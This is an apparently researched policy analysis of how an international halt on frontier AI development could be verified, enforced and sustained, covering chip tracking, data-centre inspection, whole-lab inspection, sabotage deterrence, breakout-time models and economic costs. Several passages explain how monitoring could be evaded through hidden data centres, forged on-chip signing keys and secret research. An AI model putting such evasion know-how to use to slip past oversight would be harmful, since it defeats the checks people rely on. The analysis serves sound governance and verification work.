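If one country stops developing AI, it delays progress only until the next developer catches up. Scher and colleagues estimate that the delay would be about six months if the United States stopped alone and a couple of years if China stopped too.

These are not estimates of when superintelligence would arrive. Scher and colleagues say nobody knows how long it would take to get there from the present frontier. Suppose American companies are three years from building it and stop today. A Chinese company that took six months to reach today's American level, and then advanced as fast as the Americans would have, would build it in three and a half years. The American halt would have delayed superintelligence by six months. The delay would be longer if Chinese progress slowed without new American advances to learn from, as Kokotajlo expects.

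A country could try to gain time for a slowdown by first lengthening its lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and to protect American models from theft, so that a slowdown doesn't let China overtake the United States. But these measures can make a joint slowdown harder. According to Alberto, China's Global Times called his plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. If Chinese leaders think a slowdown is meant to keep them behind, they have less reason to believe that the United States would wait with them.

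The United States and China could together gain a couple of years, which is about as much time as Amodei thinks would make a large difference. MIRI thinks alignment could take decades, which would make a couple of years far too short. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries to attract most of the others by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and to use sanctions where offers fail. So although the United States and China would start the halt by choice, it would be compulsory for any country that wanted to continue.

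## How a halt could be checked and enforced

Neither the United States nor China would stop developing AI for long without evidence that the other had stopped too. Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. For AI, it depends mostly on chips, which inspectors can count.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. It finds that researchers have thought hardest about monitoring known data centres, and less about tracking new chips or finding hidden ones. A halt would need all three, and governments would also have to act when they caught someone cheating.

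### Finding the chips that already exist

Governments would begin by making owners declare their chips. Under MIRI's draft treaty, each country would keep a register of every cluster above the 16-chip limit, including locations and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Officials would compare the declarations with the sales records of server manufacturers and of chip companies such as Nvidia and Huawei. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments also buy chips from small owners, or offer cheap electricity to those who move their chips into a monitored facility. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had certified their destruction, so that no one could secretly repair and use them.

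The draft's timetable starts with the largest sites. Countries would register clusters of 10,000 or more chips on the first day, clusters of 1,000 by the tenth day and clusters of 100 by the hundredth. Most AI chips are in relatively few large facilities, so inspectors could account for the majority quickly.

The rest would be harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Officials could probably trace many of the others, but about a million might remain unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips into China. Many of the missing chips may belong to ordinary businesses that nobody has asked. Still, a million chips could fill a hundred secret data centres, each able to exceed the treaty's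 main training limit in little more than a day.

### Tracking new chips

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Only ASML, a Dutch firm, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that these chips need. Inspectors could therefore work at a few plants and track each chip through manufacture, packaging and shipping to installation in a declared data centre.

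Arms inspectors have done similar work. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed American and Soviet inspectors to watch the gates of former missile factories for 13 years. They could weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a missile, and in some cases X-ray it. Chips are harder to judge from the outside, although AI chips currently differ from phone chips in their large memory and specialised circuits.

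Any plant that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) also describes a moratorium on all new AI chips. This would require much less trust, because rival countries could confirm from satellite images and electricity use that a plant had shut down. But it wouldn't cover chips that already exist.

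Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier chips today, though secret production could become possible if less advanced chips were enough for dangerous AI. China's growing chip industry would have to admit inspectors. Taiwan would find it difficult to join a treaty led by China because its status is disputed. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and they think a similar arrangement could cover its chip factories.

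### Checking what declared chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to distinguish permitted uses, such as running ChatGPT, from forbidden training. The simplest method is to station people in the data centre, with tamper-proof cameras and meters on the power and network cables. If the inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

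Inspectors could also audit a data centre's records, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The operator declares every job its chips have run. Inspectors rerun some of those jobs on a computer that both sides trust and check that the results match. They then add up the unexplained chip-hours and judge whether they would be enough for a forbidden training run.

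The records would have to be almost complete. The draft treaty bans training at 10²⁴ operations, which would take one H100 about 280,000 hours by Scher and colleagues' figures. A data centre with 100,000 H100s provides 72 million chip-hours a month, so its operator would have to account for more than 99.6 per cent of them to rule out a banned run that month. Smaller gaps could still add up over several months or data centres.

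Another option is to slow the connections between chips. During training, chips exchange huge amounts of data, but a model that answers questions only has to send out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside it. The groups could still run existing models, but they couldn't efficiently train a new one together. Engineers could probably do this with minor changes to existing equipment. But one group of 128 H100s could reach MIRI's low training limit in about three months, so inspectors would need smaller groups or additional checks.

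In future, manufacturers might build the monitoring into the chips. A chip could report its location, show inspectors that it was doing only what its owner had declared, or stop working unless several governments renewed its licence. Owners could keep more of their secrets, and inspectors wouldn't need to be present all the time. The weak point is the secret key each chip would use to sign its reports, because anyone who extracted it could forge them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips that could withstand tampering by a competent government. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about attaching a secure device to existing chips, and think the device would take less than two years to design and test.

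Detecting the training of a new model is much easier than making sure an existing one isn't helping with forbidden research. Now that AI agents do so much of the work at companies such as OpenAI, inspectors would have to do both. AI companies already look for users who are trying to make biological weapons, but it is unclear how many they miss.

### Looking for hidden facilities

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other parts of verification do. A large AI data centre is conspicuous because it uses so much power and gives off so much heat. One with 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling equipment rarely seen on buildings that small. Smaller data centres are harder to distinguish from the buildings around them.

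| H100s at one site | Power demand | Appearance from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 megawatts | Very hard to hide | Under 3 hours |
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Unusual cooling equipment | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Similar to a hospital or hotel | 12 days |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | Fits in a shipping container | 4 months |

In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. The sample was small, and since the test used public images, intelligence agencies can probably do better.

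Electricity records are also most useful for large sites. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide. That was probably an undercount, but even if there are a few thousand, inspectors could visit them. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres use more than 0.1 megawatts, as do many ordinary businesses.

All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say that even a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if a government made a serious effort to conceal it.

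The people involved in a secret data centre may be easier to find than the building. It would need technicians, suppliers and researchers, some of whom might report it because they share the fears that led to the halt. MIRI's draft would forbid governments from punishing whistleblowers and would offer them and their families asylum. Officials could also interview leading AI researchers and keep track of where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for intelligence agencies to notice if many of them vanished from public work. A handful of people developing a new method on ordinary computers would be much harder to detect.

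A country that suspected a secret project could ask for a challenge inspection. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision, up to 20 times a year. But the Council would decide by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block an inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its spies or treat the refusal as evidence of cheating.

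### Whether a halt has to wait for better hardware

Some of these methods are available today. Barnett and colleagues graded their technological readiness in July 2025, as these examples show.

| No technical obstacle | Needs significant work | No working prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments | Moving chips into declared data centres | Chips that report their location |
| Inspecting and monitoring data centres | Inspecting chip factories | Monitoring built into chips |
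| Confirming that a chip factory has closed | Auditors inside AI companies | AI systems that act as auditors |
| Whistleblowers and espionage | Inference-only chips | Monitoring of consumer computers |

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. Some people think a halt has to wait for those tools. They argue that the United States and China would refuse any monitoring that exposed their commercial and military secrets, and that the technology for checking compliance without exposing them can't yet withstand a determined government's attempts to defeat it. They also worry that an agreement signed too early might let one side cheat while the other complied.

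Choussat and Khoja (2026), of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, disagree. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, they propose "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would each work inside the other country's leading AI companies. The inspectors could enter offices and data centres, question employees, and read internal messages, code and records of what the chips were doing, but they couldn't change anything. AI agents would help them search the records for suspicious activity.

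This would let inspectors enforce rules that chip monitoring alone could not. For instance, they could see whether a company was letting AI agents do research unsupervised, or which of a model's abilities its training was meant to improve. They could also limit how long agents worked on their own. Choussat and Khoja believe that such inspections might delay dangerous development for many years while engineers built better tools.

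The main drawback is that Chinese inspectors inside OpenAI would learn how it trains its models, and American inspectors would learn the same about Alibaba. Choussat and Khoja reply that these secrets are already hard to protect because employees change jobs, companies share discoveries widely among their staff, and governments can bribe insiders or hack the networks. They think a country that raced ahead would soon lose its secrets anyway.

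That reply is only partly convincing. A spy may steal some of a company's methods, but whole-lab inspection would give a rival government nearly all of them, along with detailed knowledge of the company's security. If the agreement then collapsed, both countries would resume the race with each other's best ideas. Choussat and Khoja compare their plan to the inspections in which Americans and Russians counted each other's nuclear warheads, but an inspector can count warheads without learning how to build them.

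Companies that hesitate to give outside evaluators full access would presumably be even less willing to admit officials from a rival country. Inspectors checking a whole lab would also depend on the company's own monitoring, which has had serious gaps at OpenAI.

Still, waiting for better hardware would give companies time to build more capable models, and secure new chips would not reveal old ones that someone had hidden. MIRI's researchers want to develop such hardware, but they too would start with human inspectors. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they studied need years of work, though they think physical access can often replace them. The governments could begin with the largest companies and data centres, where inspectors would be most effective, and use less intrusive methods as these became available. Military data centres would remain difficult to inspect, because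 neither country is likely to open them fully to the other. MIRI's draft would allow more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at such sites, although the technology for those checks is the least mature.

### From domestic law to force

Governments have to decide whether the evidence inspectors report amounts to a violation. A strange power reading might come from a faulty meter or a secret training run, and officials who badly want the agreement to survive may prefer to blame the meter.

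Domestic law would deal with most violations by companies and individuals. Each country would make forbidden training a crime and give a national agency the power to punish it. Some private businesses are already under permanent supervision. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. The government might have to compensate owners if it took their chips. But domestic law is of little use when the government itself is secretly running a forbidden project.

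Export controls would keep chips, and the machines that make them, away from countries outside the agreement. Under MIRI's draft, even a sale of chip-making equipment between members would need the Council's approval, because a factory can keep producing chips for years after its owner leaves the agreement. Some restricted goods have reached China despite America's existing controls, but a coalition that included both countries would have fewer gaps to close.

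If these controls failed, governments could impose sanctions. The Council could demand closer monitoring, order a country to give up its chips, or call on other members to restrict trade. In an emergency this might be too slow. A member accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. In that time, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach the main training limit more than 40 times. Inspectors at the site who could get the power cut off immediately would help. Sanctions may also fail. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite years of sanctions.

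MIRI's draft would allow countries, as a last resort, to sabotage a project, seize its chips or attack its data centres. A country that did so would have to state publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop. It could not annex territory or try to overthrow the other government. Members would promise not to retaliate against an attack that met these conditions, and the Council would review it afterwards.

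Governments have taken such measures against nuclear programmes. The United States and Israel reportedly created Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre, or China bombed an American one, it could start a nuclear war. The threat of force is therefore least credible between the United States and China, the two countries whose compliance matters most.

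Scher and colleagues mention some ways to act against cheating without dropping bombs. Each country could have a switch that permanently disabled the other's chips, or the two could put important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them if the agreement broke down. But either arrangement would give a foreign government power over a large part of a country's economy, which it might be tempted to use in an unrelated dispute.

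### Deterrence by sabotage

States might also restrain each other without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a system modelled on Cold War mutual assured destruction. Each state would threaten to sabotage any rival project that came close to a destabilising level of AI. If every government expected its project to fail, none would gain by racing. Barnett and colleagues explain that the strategy also includes export controls and strong security, to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

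The strategy doesn't require rivals to trust each other or agree on rules. A government that feared a rival's superintelligence would have a reason to sabotage it with or without a treaty. Choussat and Khoja see sabotage as a fallback if either country refused to admit inspectors. They credit Hendrycks with the idea behind whole-lab inspection.

Critics call this form of deterrence unstable, partly because no test can reliably predict when an AI project will become dangerous, whereas everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. A government might therefore attack a harmless training run, or wait until it was too late to stop a dangerous one. The threat of attack also gives governments a reason to hide and fortify their data centres, which would make it harder for rivals to know what they were doing.

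Nuclear deterrence also differs in that a country threatens to respond to an attack, so if deterrence works it never has to use its weapons. To stop an AI project, a country would have to strike first, in peacetime, and perhaps again whenever its rival rebuilt. The rival might retaliate against the attacker's data centres or something else. Choussat and Khoja themselves warn that retaliatory sabotage could grow into a wider conflict.

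A treaty like MIRI's would also ultimately depend on the threat of sabotage. But it would give inspectors a chance to clear up false alarms, and a country accused of cheating could avoid an attack by letting them in.

### Keeping everyone a known time from breakout

Breakout occurs when a party resumes forbidden development, secretly or openly, to gain a lead. Negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran faced the same danger, so they limited Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium so that it would need at least a year to produce enough material for a bomb. Iran could keep a civilian nuclear programme, and other governments would have time to respond if it broke the rules.

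An AI agreement could use the same principle. As well as assessing whether today's models are safe, experts would estimate how long a well-funded team would take to get from those models to a dangerous one. Governments would then choose limits that kept this time long enough. The more capable the permitted models were, the fewer chips each party could have. If someone published a much better training method, all parties might have to give up some chips or delete the weights of their strongest models.

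The estimate would be much less certain than it was for Iran. Nuclear inspectors could calculate breakout time from the number of centrifuges and the amount of uranium. But nobody knows how much computing a dangerous AI would need, and AI systems can speed up the research that leads to their successors. One way to allow for this is to aim for a breakout time of two or three years, in the hope that the real one would be at least a year.

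Suppose a dangerous model would take 10²⁷ operations to train, the level at which two of the proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison would ban training. On the assumptions in the table above, training it would take a little over three years with 10,000 H100s, about four months with 100,000, and 12 days with a million. The United States and China have far more chips than that, and each could seize the data centres on its own territory. To keep them three years from breakout, an agreement would have to require that most of their chips be destroyed, moved abroad or set up so that someone else could disable them.

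President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran deal in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits, and Iran began to exceed them the following year. The collapse shows that a new government can abandon an agreement even when the other side is complying. A halt on AI would face that risk at every change of leadership in Washington or Beijing. The collapse doesn't show that the inspections failed or that a one-year margin was too short.

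An AI agreement might be harder to abandon than the Iran nuclear deal in one respect. The Iran deal did not limit American nuclear weapons, so the United States could leave it without starting an arms race with an equal. Leaving an AI agreement would free China to race as well. But the consequences of a collapse could also arrive much faster. Iran still had no bomb when Israel and the United States attacked it in 2025, seven years after the American withdrawal. If a country left an AI agreement with its data centres intact, the consequences might arrive within months.

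## How long a halt could hold as technology improves

A halt becomes harder to keep the longer it lasts. At first, only a project with a very large number of chips could threaten it. Ten years later, a much smaller project might, if researchers have found methods that need fewer chips or factories have made more of them. Either change shortens the time needed for breakout, so limits that were strict enough at the start become too loose.

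### How quickly better methods close the gap

Suppose the leading developers stop, and a violator carries on in secret with a tenth of the compute they had been using. If methods improve threefold each year, the violator gets three times as much from its chips after one year and nine times as much after two. Soon after that it draws level with the frontier, which has not moved. The general formula is:

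years to parity = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly efficiency factor)

The compute ratio is the leaders' compute divided by the violator's, and ln is the natural logarithm. With a ratio of 10 and threefold yearly progress, the formula gives 2.30 ÷ 1.10, or 2.1 years.

| Violator's share of frontier compute | Methods improve 3× a year | 6× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.6 years |
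| 1% | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.1 years |

A violator with 1 per cent of the compute needs only twice as long as one with 10 per cent. If inspectors found nine-tenths of a violator's hidden chips, they would delay it by about two years at the threefold rate and by less than seven months at the 60-fold rate.

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 estimate by Ho et al., which Carlsmith and Scher et al. both cite. They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. At those rates, the compute needed falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year, so a violator with a tenth of the compute would need 1.4 to 3.9 years to make up the difference.

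The sixfold rate is just above that range. The 60-fold rate is far above it and represents a case in which AI systems take over most of the research and speed it up enormously. Carlsmith thinks automation could make methods improve faster than they have so far.

If governments halted development well short of any dangerous model, a violator that caught up with the halted frontier would still be some way from superintelligence. But better methods also weaken the legal limits on training. MIRI's draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. If a dangerous model would take 10²⁷ operations with today's methods, a developer would need methods 1,000 times more efficient to train it within the limit. That would take 6.3 years at the threefold annual rate and 3.9 years at the sixfold rate.

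The draft's limit on unmonitored chips would become ineffective even sooner. At the threefold rate, after two and a half years a single H100 could do what a cluster of 16 does today. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous too. They are unsure whether governments could monitor people's own computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

Progress can also come in jumps. By an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. If a violator with a tenth of the frontier's compute found an improvement that large on the first day, it would catch up in less than four months instead of two years. Inspectors could tighten the limits on a schedule to account for steady progress, but they might get no warning of a jump. Researchers might also find a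 wholly different way to build AI that needs far less compute, and limits on chips would then do little.

### Why a halt should slow research

The table assumes that a violator's methods improve as fast as the whole industry's do now. A halt should make that much harder. Researchers at many companies test ideas on enormous clusters, and each company learns from what the others publish or leak. A secret project would have to find most improvements itself, with few people and few chips for experiments. Carlsmith expects progress to slow if a pause greatly reduces the number of people working on AI capabilities and the compute they can use. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* suggests that investors would also leave quickly under a long ban, and that students would choose other careers if they expected it to last more than a few years.

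If each improvement takes twice as long to find, every time in the table doubles. A violator with 1 per cent of the compute would then need 8.4 years instead of 4.2 in the threefold case. But if the halt let people keep using existing models, a secret project could use them for research, which could offset some of the slowdown.

Scher and colleagues would ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, rather than rely on research slowing by itself. A technique for training large models on scattered consumer hardware, for example, could do both. The ban might later cover approaches other than today's neural networks. They say restricting research is normally a bad idea, and they want to keep the ban as narrow as possible.

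Within one country, such a ban could work reasonably well. Carlsmith points out that governments already forbid some research on chemical and biological weapons, and he thinks a serious government effort could deter most people from breaking the law. Inspectors could also learn something from the training runs that the treaty allows, since a technique that wasn't on the approved list would suggest that someone had been doing forbidden research.

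### Why research is the hardest part to verify

A country would find it much harder to check another's research than its data centres, because a researcher can work out a better training method on a whiteboard and test it on a modest number of chips. Carlsmith thinks the United States might become confident that China was building no new data centres but still be unable to rule out a secret research programme using chips that had escaped monitoring. There is a precedent in biological weapons. The Soviet Union joined the convention banning them, which had no effective verification system, and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years at many sites.

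Inspectors would also have to tell forbidden research from the safety research that the halt is meant to make time for. The AI Futures Project has warned that the two are hard to distinguish. For instance, a team that learned how a model reasons might also learn how to make it reason better.

Governments could find more violations with more surveillance, but Carlsmith considers the amount needed for high confidence much more frightening than monitoring chips. Governments would need to know what thousands of scientists were thinking about and discussing, at home and abroad. Even an agreement to share safety findings could shorten a halt, because the findings might include methods that a secret project could use.

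Suspicion alone could do much to undermine a halt. If the United States and China each believed the other was still improving its methods in secret, each would have a reason to do the same, even if its leaders thought the research was dangerous. Both would get closer to breakout without adding chips or training a large model. Carlsmith thinks such a hidden race would limit how long a halt could last. Leaders who foresaw that limit might leave early or never sign.

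Governments could instead let research continue and lower the compute limits to compensate, which would require much less surveillance. But at the threefold rate, they would have to reduce MIRI's main limit from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²¹ operations within five years. The current draft allows training runs of that size without approval, so by then the treaty would restrict many small projects that it was designed to leave alone.

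### How growing compute shortens the response window

Even if all research stopped, a halt would weaken as long as factories kept making chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this for two rival countries, one six months behind the other. It assumes that both stop developing AI once AI can automate machine-learning engineering, and estimates how long the trailing country would need to catch up if it secretly started again.

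The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. Let *a* be the speed of its own research, *G* the gap in capability and *δ* the share of that gap it closes each month by learning from the leader. Its total speed is *a* + *δG*, so it slows down as the gap narrows and there is less left to learn. If *a* stays constant, the follower catches a halted leader in ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *δ* months, where *u* is the ratio of *δG* to *a* when the leader stops. In Gan's main example, 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from learning from the leader, and it takes 12 months to close its six-month lag.

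During the halt, though, compute doubles every six months. After two years the follower has 16 times as many chips, which Gan assumes let it do research only four times as fast, because research has diminishing returns. It could then catch up in 5.74 months, even though neither country's AI has improved.

The catch-up time sets the leader's response window, which is how long the leader has to act on a breakout before the breakout becomes decisive. Gan gives each outcome a value to work out when this window becomes too short. A halt that both countries keep is worth 2.5 to each, and a race is worth 1.0 to each. A country that breaks out successfully gets 3.2, and the one left behind gets 0.6. Unlike in the stag hunt, a country would gain by successfully cheating on a partner that cooperated, so the two countries need monitoring.

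If inspectors catch the cheater in time, the leader restarts its own programme and both countries get 1.0, the value of a race. A 32 per cent chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating, because the expected value of cheating is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as keeping the agreement. As the window shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep that chance at 32 per cent, which costs more. But each country gains only 1.5 by halting instead of racing, so it won't pay more than that for inspections.

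| Months into the halt | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of the monitoring needed (limit 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 |

After 18.9 months of the halt, the window has fallen to 6.89 months and the cost has reached 1.5. From then on, both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating.

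The agreement could last longer if both countries also promised to do the same safety research and verified it. In Gan's example, this makes the halt safer and therefore more valuable, so they would keep it going until month 25.5. If monitoring cost half as much, they could continue at least until month 31.8. After that, a cheater would not have time to catch up before everyone restarted at month 36, when the halt is due to end. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would never agree to halt. If the leader needed two months to restart after an alarm, the agreement would fail at month 10.9.

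### Why 18.9 months is not a forecast

Gan calls the calibration illustrative. The lag and catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured what a halt or a successful breakout would be worth to Washington or Beijing. Small changes to these assumptions can change the result a lot. For example, a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so at the original price of monitoring the agreement could never start. When Gan replaces the chosen risks with those from the paper's own simulation of AI development, in which a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, restarting would be so dangerous that the leader couldn't credibly threaten it.

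The example may be too pessimistic about what a breakout achieves. It counts a follower that overtakes the halted leader as having won, but in the same simulation the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced AI first, in month 39.6. The follower's temporary lead would matter only if it could use that lead to do something decisive. If decision-makers feared superintelligence enough to prefer a halt to a successful breakout, they would have no reason to cheat, and a shrinking window would matter much less.

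In another way the example is optimistic, because with a 32 per cent chance of being caught, 68 per cent of breakouts would succeed. A 32 per cent risk is enough to deter a government that weighs the odds exactly as Gan assumes, but not one that is reckless or badly informed. Even on the first day, the countries would need about three and a half times as much monitoring as they would be willing to buy to reduce the chance of success to 10 per cent.

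### What capping chip production would change

In Gan's model, the countries' agreement does not affect the growth of compute. A real treaty could, for instance through the cap on chip production that MIRI's draft allows. If the stock of chips stopped growing, the follower's catch-up time would stop shrinking and, by the paper's equations, stay at about 15 months for as long as both sides complied. A looser cap that only slowed the growth would delay the agreement's failure but not prevent it.

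A cap on chips would achieve much less if research continued. If methods improved threefold a year, a fixed stock of chips would do as much as a stock that doubled every seven and a half months with today's methods. That is nearly as fast as the six-month doubling in Gan's example. The comparison is rough, because methods that reduce the computation needed for training don't speed up research to the same extent. Still, a long halt would probably have to restrict both chips and research into methods. Freezing both would only stop breakout time from shrinking, so governments that wanted more time would also have to remove existing chips.

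### What happens to the chips when a halt ends

Growing compute also creates a danger after a halt ends. A compute overhang is computing capacity that builds up during a halt and allows a sudden jump in capability when development resumes. If compute doubled every six months, developers would have 64 times as much after three years. They might then develop several generations of AI so quickly that safety researchers would have little time to study any of them.

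AI Impacts reviewed several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good example of an overhang. The closest was the land speed record, which stalled in 1939 when the Second World War diverted industry. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime, and after a jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, speeds rose rapidly for two years. In most technologies where progress stopped, it resumed at a similar pace or more slowly.

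A halt on AI may last partly because governments and institutions rarely lift a ban completely. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Strict guidelines replaced the halt after a conference the following year, and the rules have never returned to what they were before the halt. AI Impacts expects a ban on AI to slow the development of better chips, because AI companies are among the main buyers.

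This is some reason to doubt that an overhang would be as large as people fear, but it applies best to a ban that one government lifts in an orderly way. If a treaty collapsed because one country cheated, both sides might drop every restriction at once and spend whatever it took to win. A treaty that let factories keep making chips so that people could keep using existing models would also preserve much of the demand for chips that AI Impacts expects to fall.

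An overhang might make AI development safer in some cases. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes the risk of having a powerful model in use, which accumulates every month, from the risk of moving to a more capable model, which depends on how far developers advance and not on how fast. The paper's scenario covers 18 months of development at full speed, from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe during that period.

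Suppose developers pause for 12 months at the start of this period and learn nothing about safety in that time. Their models are not yet very dangerous, so the extra year adds little risk. When they resume, they have four times as much compute and pass through the later, more dangerous stages faster. As a result, the chance of catastrophe falls by 4.72 percentage points. If they instead begin the pause after month 12.8, the chance of catastrophe rises, because they spend a year with a much more dangerous model in use.

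The early pause helps only if taking a step faster doesn't make it more dangerous. People who worry about an overhang doubt this, since a team in a hurry may miss warning signs that a slower one would notice. Gan acknowledges that faster development after a pause could add risk if hazard rises more than in proportion to speed.

Safety research that makes progress during the pause strengthens the case for stopping early. At the productivity Gan assumes, an extra month helps most at the start, because what researchers learn protects every later model. If developers return to their original pace after the pause, extra time with the usual amount of safety research stops reducing the risk at month 15.9. Bostrom's argument for pausing late depends on better AI making safety research more productive. When Gan assumes that this productivity triples over the period and that half of the early knowledge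 becomes obsolete, the best time to begin a 12-month pause is month 9.2. But waiting until then lowers the chance of catastrophe only slightly, from 30 per cent with an immediate pause to 27 per cent.

### A few years, ten years or decades

Carlsmith thinks a large coalition that controlled compute could be reasonably confident that nobody would build world-ending AI for at least a few years, and perhaps much longer. He doubts that a halt could last for decades, mainly because secret research is hard to detect. Holliday supports a plan for inference-only chips that would involve a stop of about ten years. Scher and colleagues want a halt that lasts as long as alignment requires, potentially decades, but they concede this may not be practical.

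These claims conflict less than they seem to because they address different questions. Carlsmith judges what governments could sustain, Holliday describes how long a proposed stop would last, and Scher and colleagues start from how long safety work might take.

Under the parity formula, a halt can keep a violator with a fraction *s* of the frontier's compute from catching up for *N* years only if the violator's methods improve by a factor of at most (1/*s*)^(1/*N*) a year.

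| Violator's share of frontier compute | 3-year halt | 10-year halt | 30-year halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2× a year | 1.26× | 1.08× |
| 1% | 4.6× a year | 1.58× | 1.17× |
| 0.1% | 10× a year | 2.0× | 1.26× |

At the threefold rate, a three-year halt would hold against a violator with 1 per cent of the frontier's compute, but not against one with 10 per cent. This fits Carlsmith's view that a few years are feasible if governments can find most of the chips. Gan's 18.9 months is shorter, mostly because compute grows so quickly in that example. A firm cap on chip production would make a halt of a few years easier to achieve. Plan A's five-year pause would need such a cap, or monitoring cheap enough to keep up with the growth in compute.

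A ten-year halt would hold against a violator with 1 per cent of the compute only if the violator's methods improved less than half as fast as the 2024 estimate implies. That seems possible if most AI researchers moved to other work and a secret project had few chips for experiments. Making new chips inference-only would help by keeping them out of such a project, but the project could still get more out of old chips.

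For a halt to last 30 years, the same violator's methods would have to improve at about a seventh of that pace, with no breakthrough as large as the transformer. If governments kept hidden compute down to 0.1 per cent, methods could improve somewhat faster, by 26 per cent a year. That is still far below the threefold rate, so a halt of decades depends heavily on the research ban, the part of MIRI's treaty that would be hardest for inspectors to check.

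## What a long halt would cost the economy

Limits on chip production and research would help a halt last, but they would also cut short one of the largest investment programmes in history. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are committing more than $700 billion to capital spending in 2026, most of it for AI, according to McKinsey's *Frontiers of compute*. That is equal to roughly 2 per cent of annual US GDP, though some of it is spent abroad or on imported chips.

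Some of this spending pays for running existing models, which could continue during a halt, and the rest pays for developing new ones. The economic damage depends largely on how big each part is.

### What depends on new models

Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project want companies to publish how they divide their compute. Their paper *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) gives an example disclosure in which a developer uses 64 per cent of its compute for research on new capabilities and only 19 per cent to serve customers. Most of the rest goes to safeguards and other research or sits idle. The figures are illustrative, and the real split may differ a lot between companies.

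If this developer stopped its capabilities research, it could serve more than four times as much demand without buying another chip. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests temporarily requiring companies to use all their compute for inference. Prices would probably fall and people would use more AI, but the developer would have little reason to order new chips for some time.

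Its sales could hold up better. Customers already pay for existing models, and Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* argues that mainstream businesses are adopting AI slowly and that few can make full use of the newest systems. The columnist's bank has yet to build a chatbot that can sort out a problem with a transfer. Such businesses could spend years adopting models already on sale.

A halt might even make some developers profitable. Suppose a company has revenue of $10 billion a year and spends $4 billion on serving customers and $12 billion on research and training, so it loses $6 billion a year. If a halt eliminated most of the research and training spending, the company would make money, as long as competitors with similar models didn't force its prices down too far.

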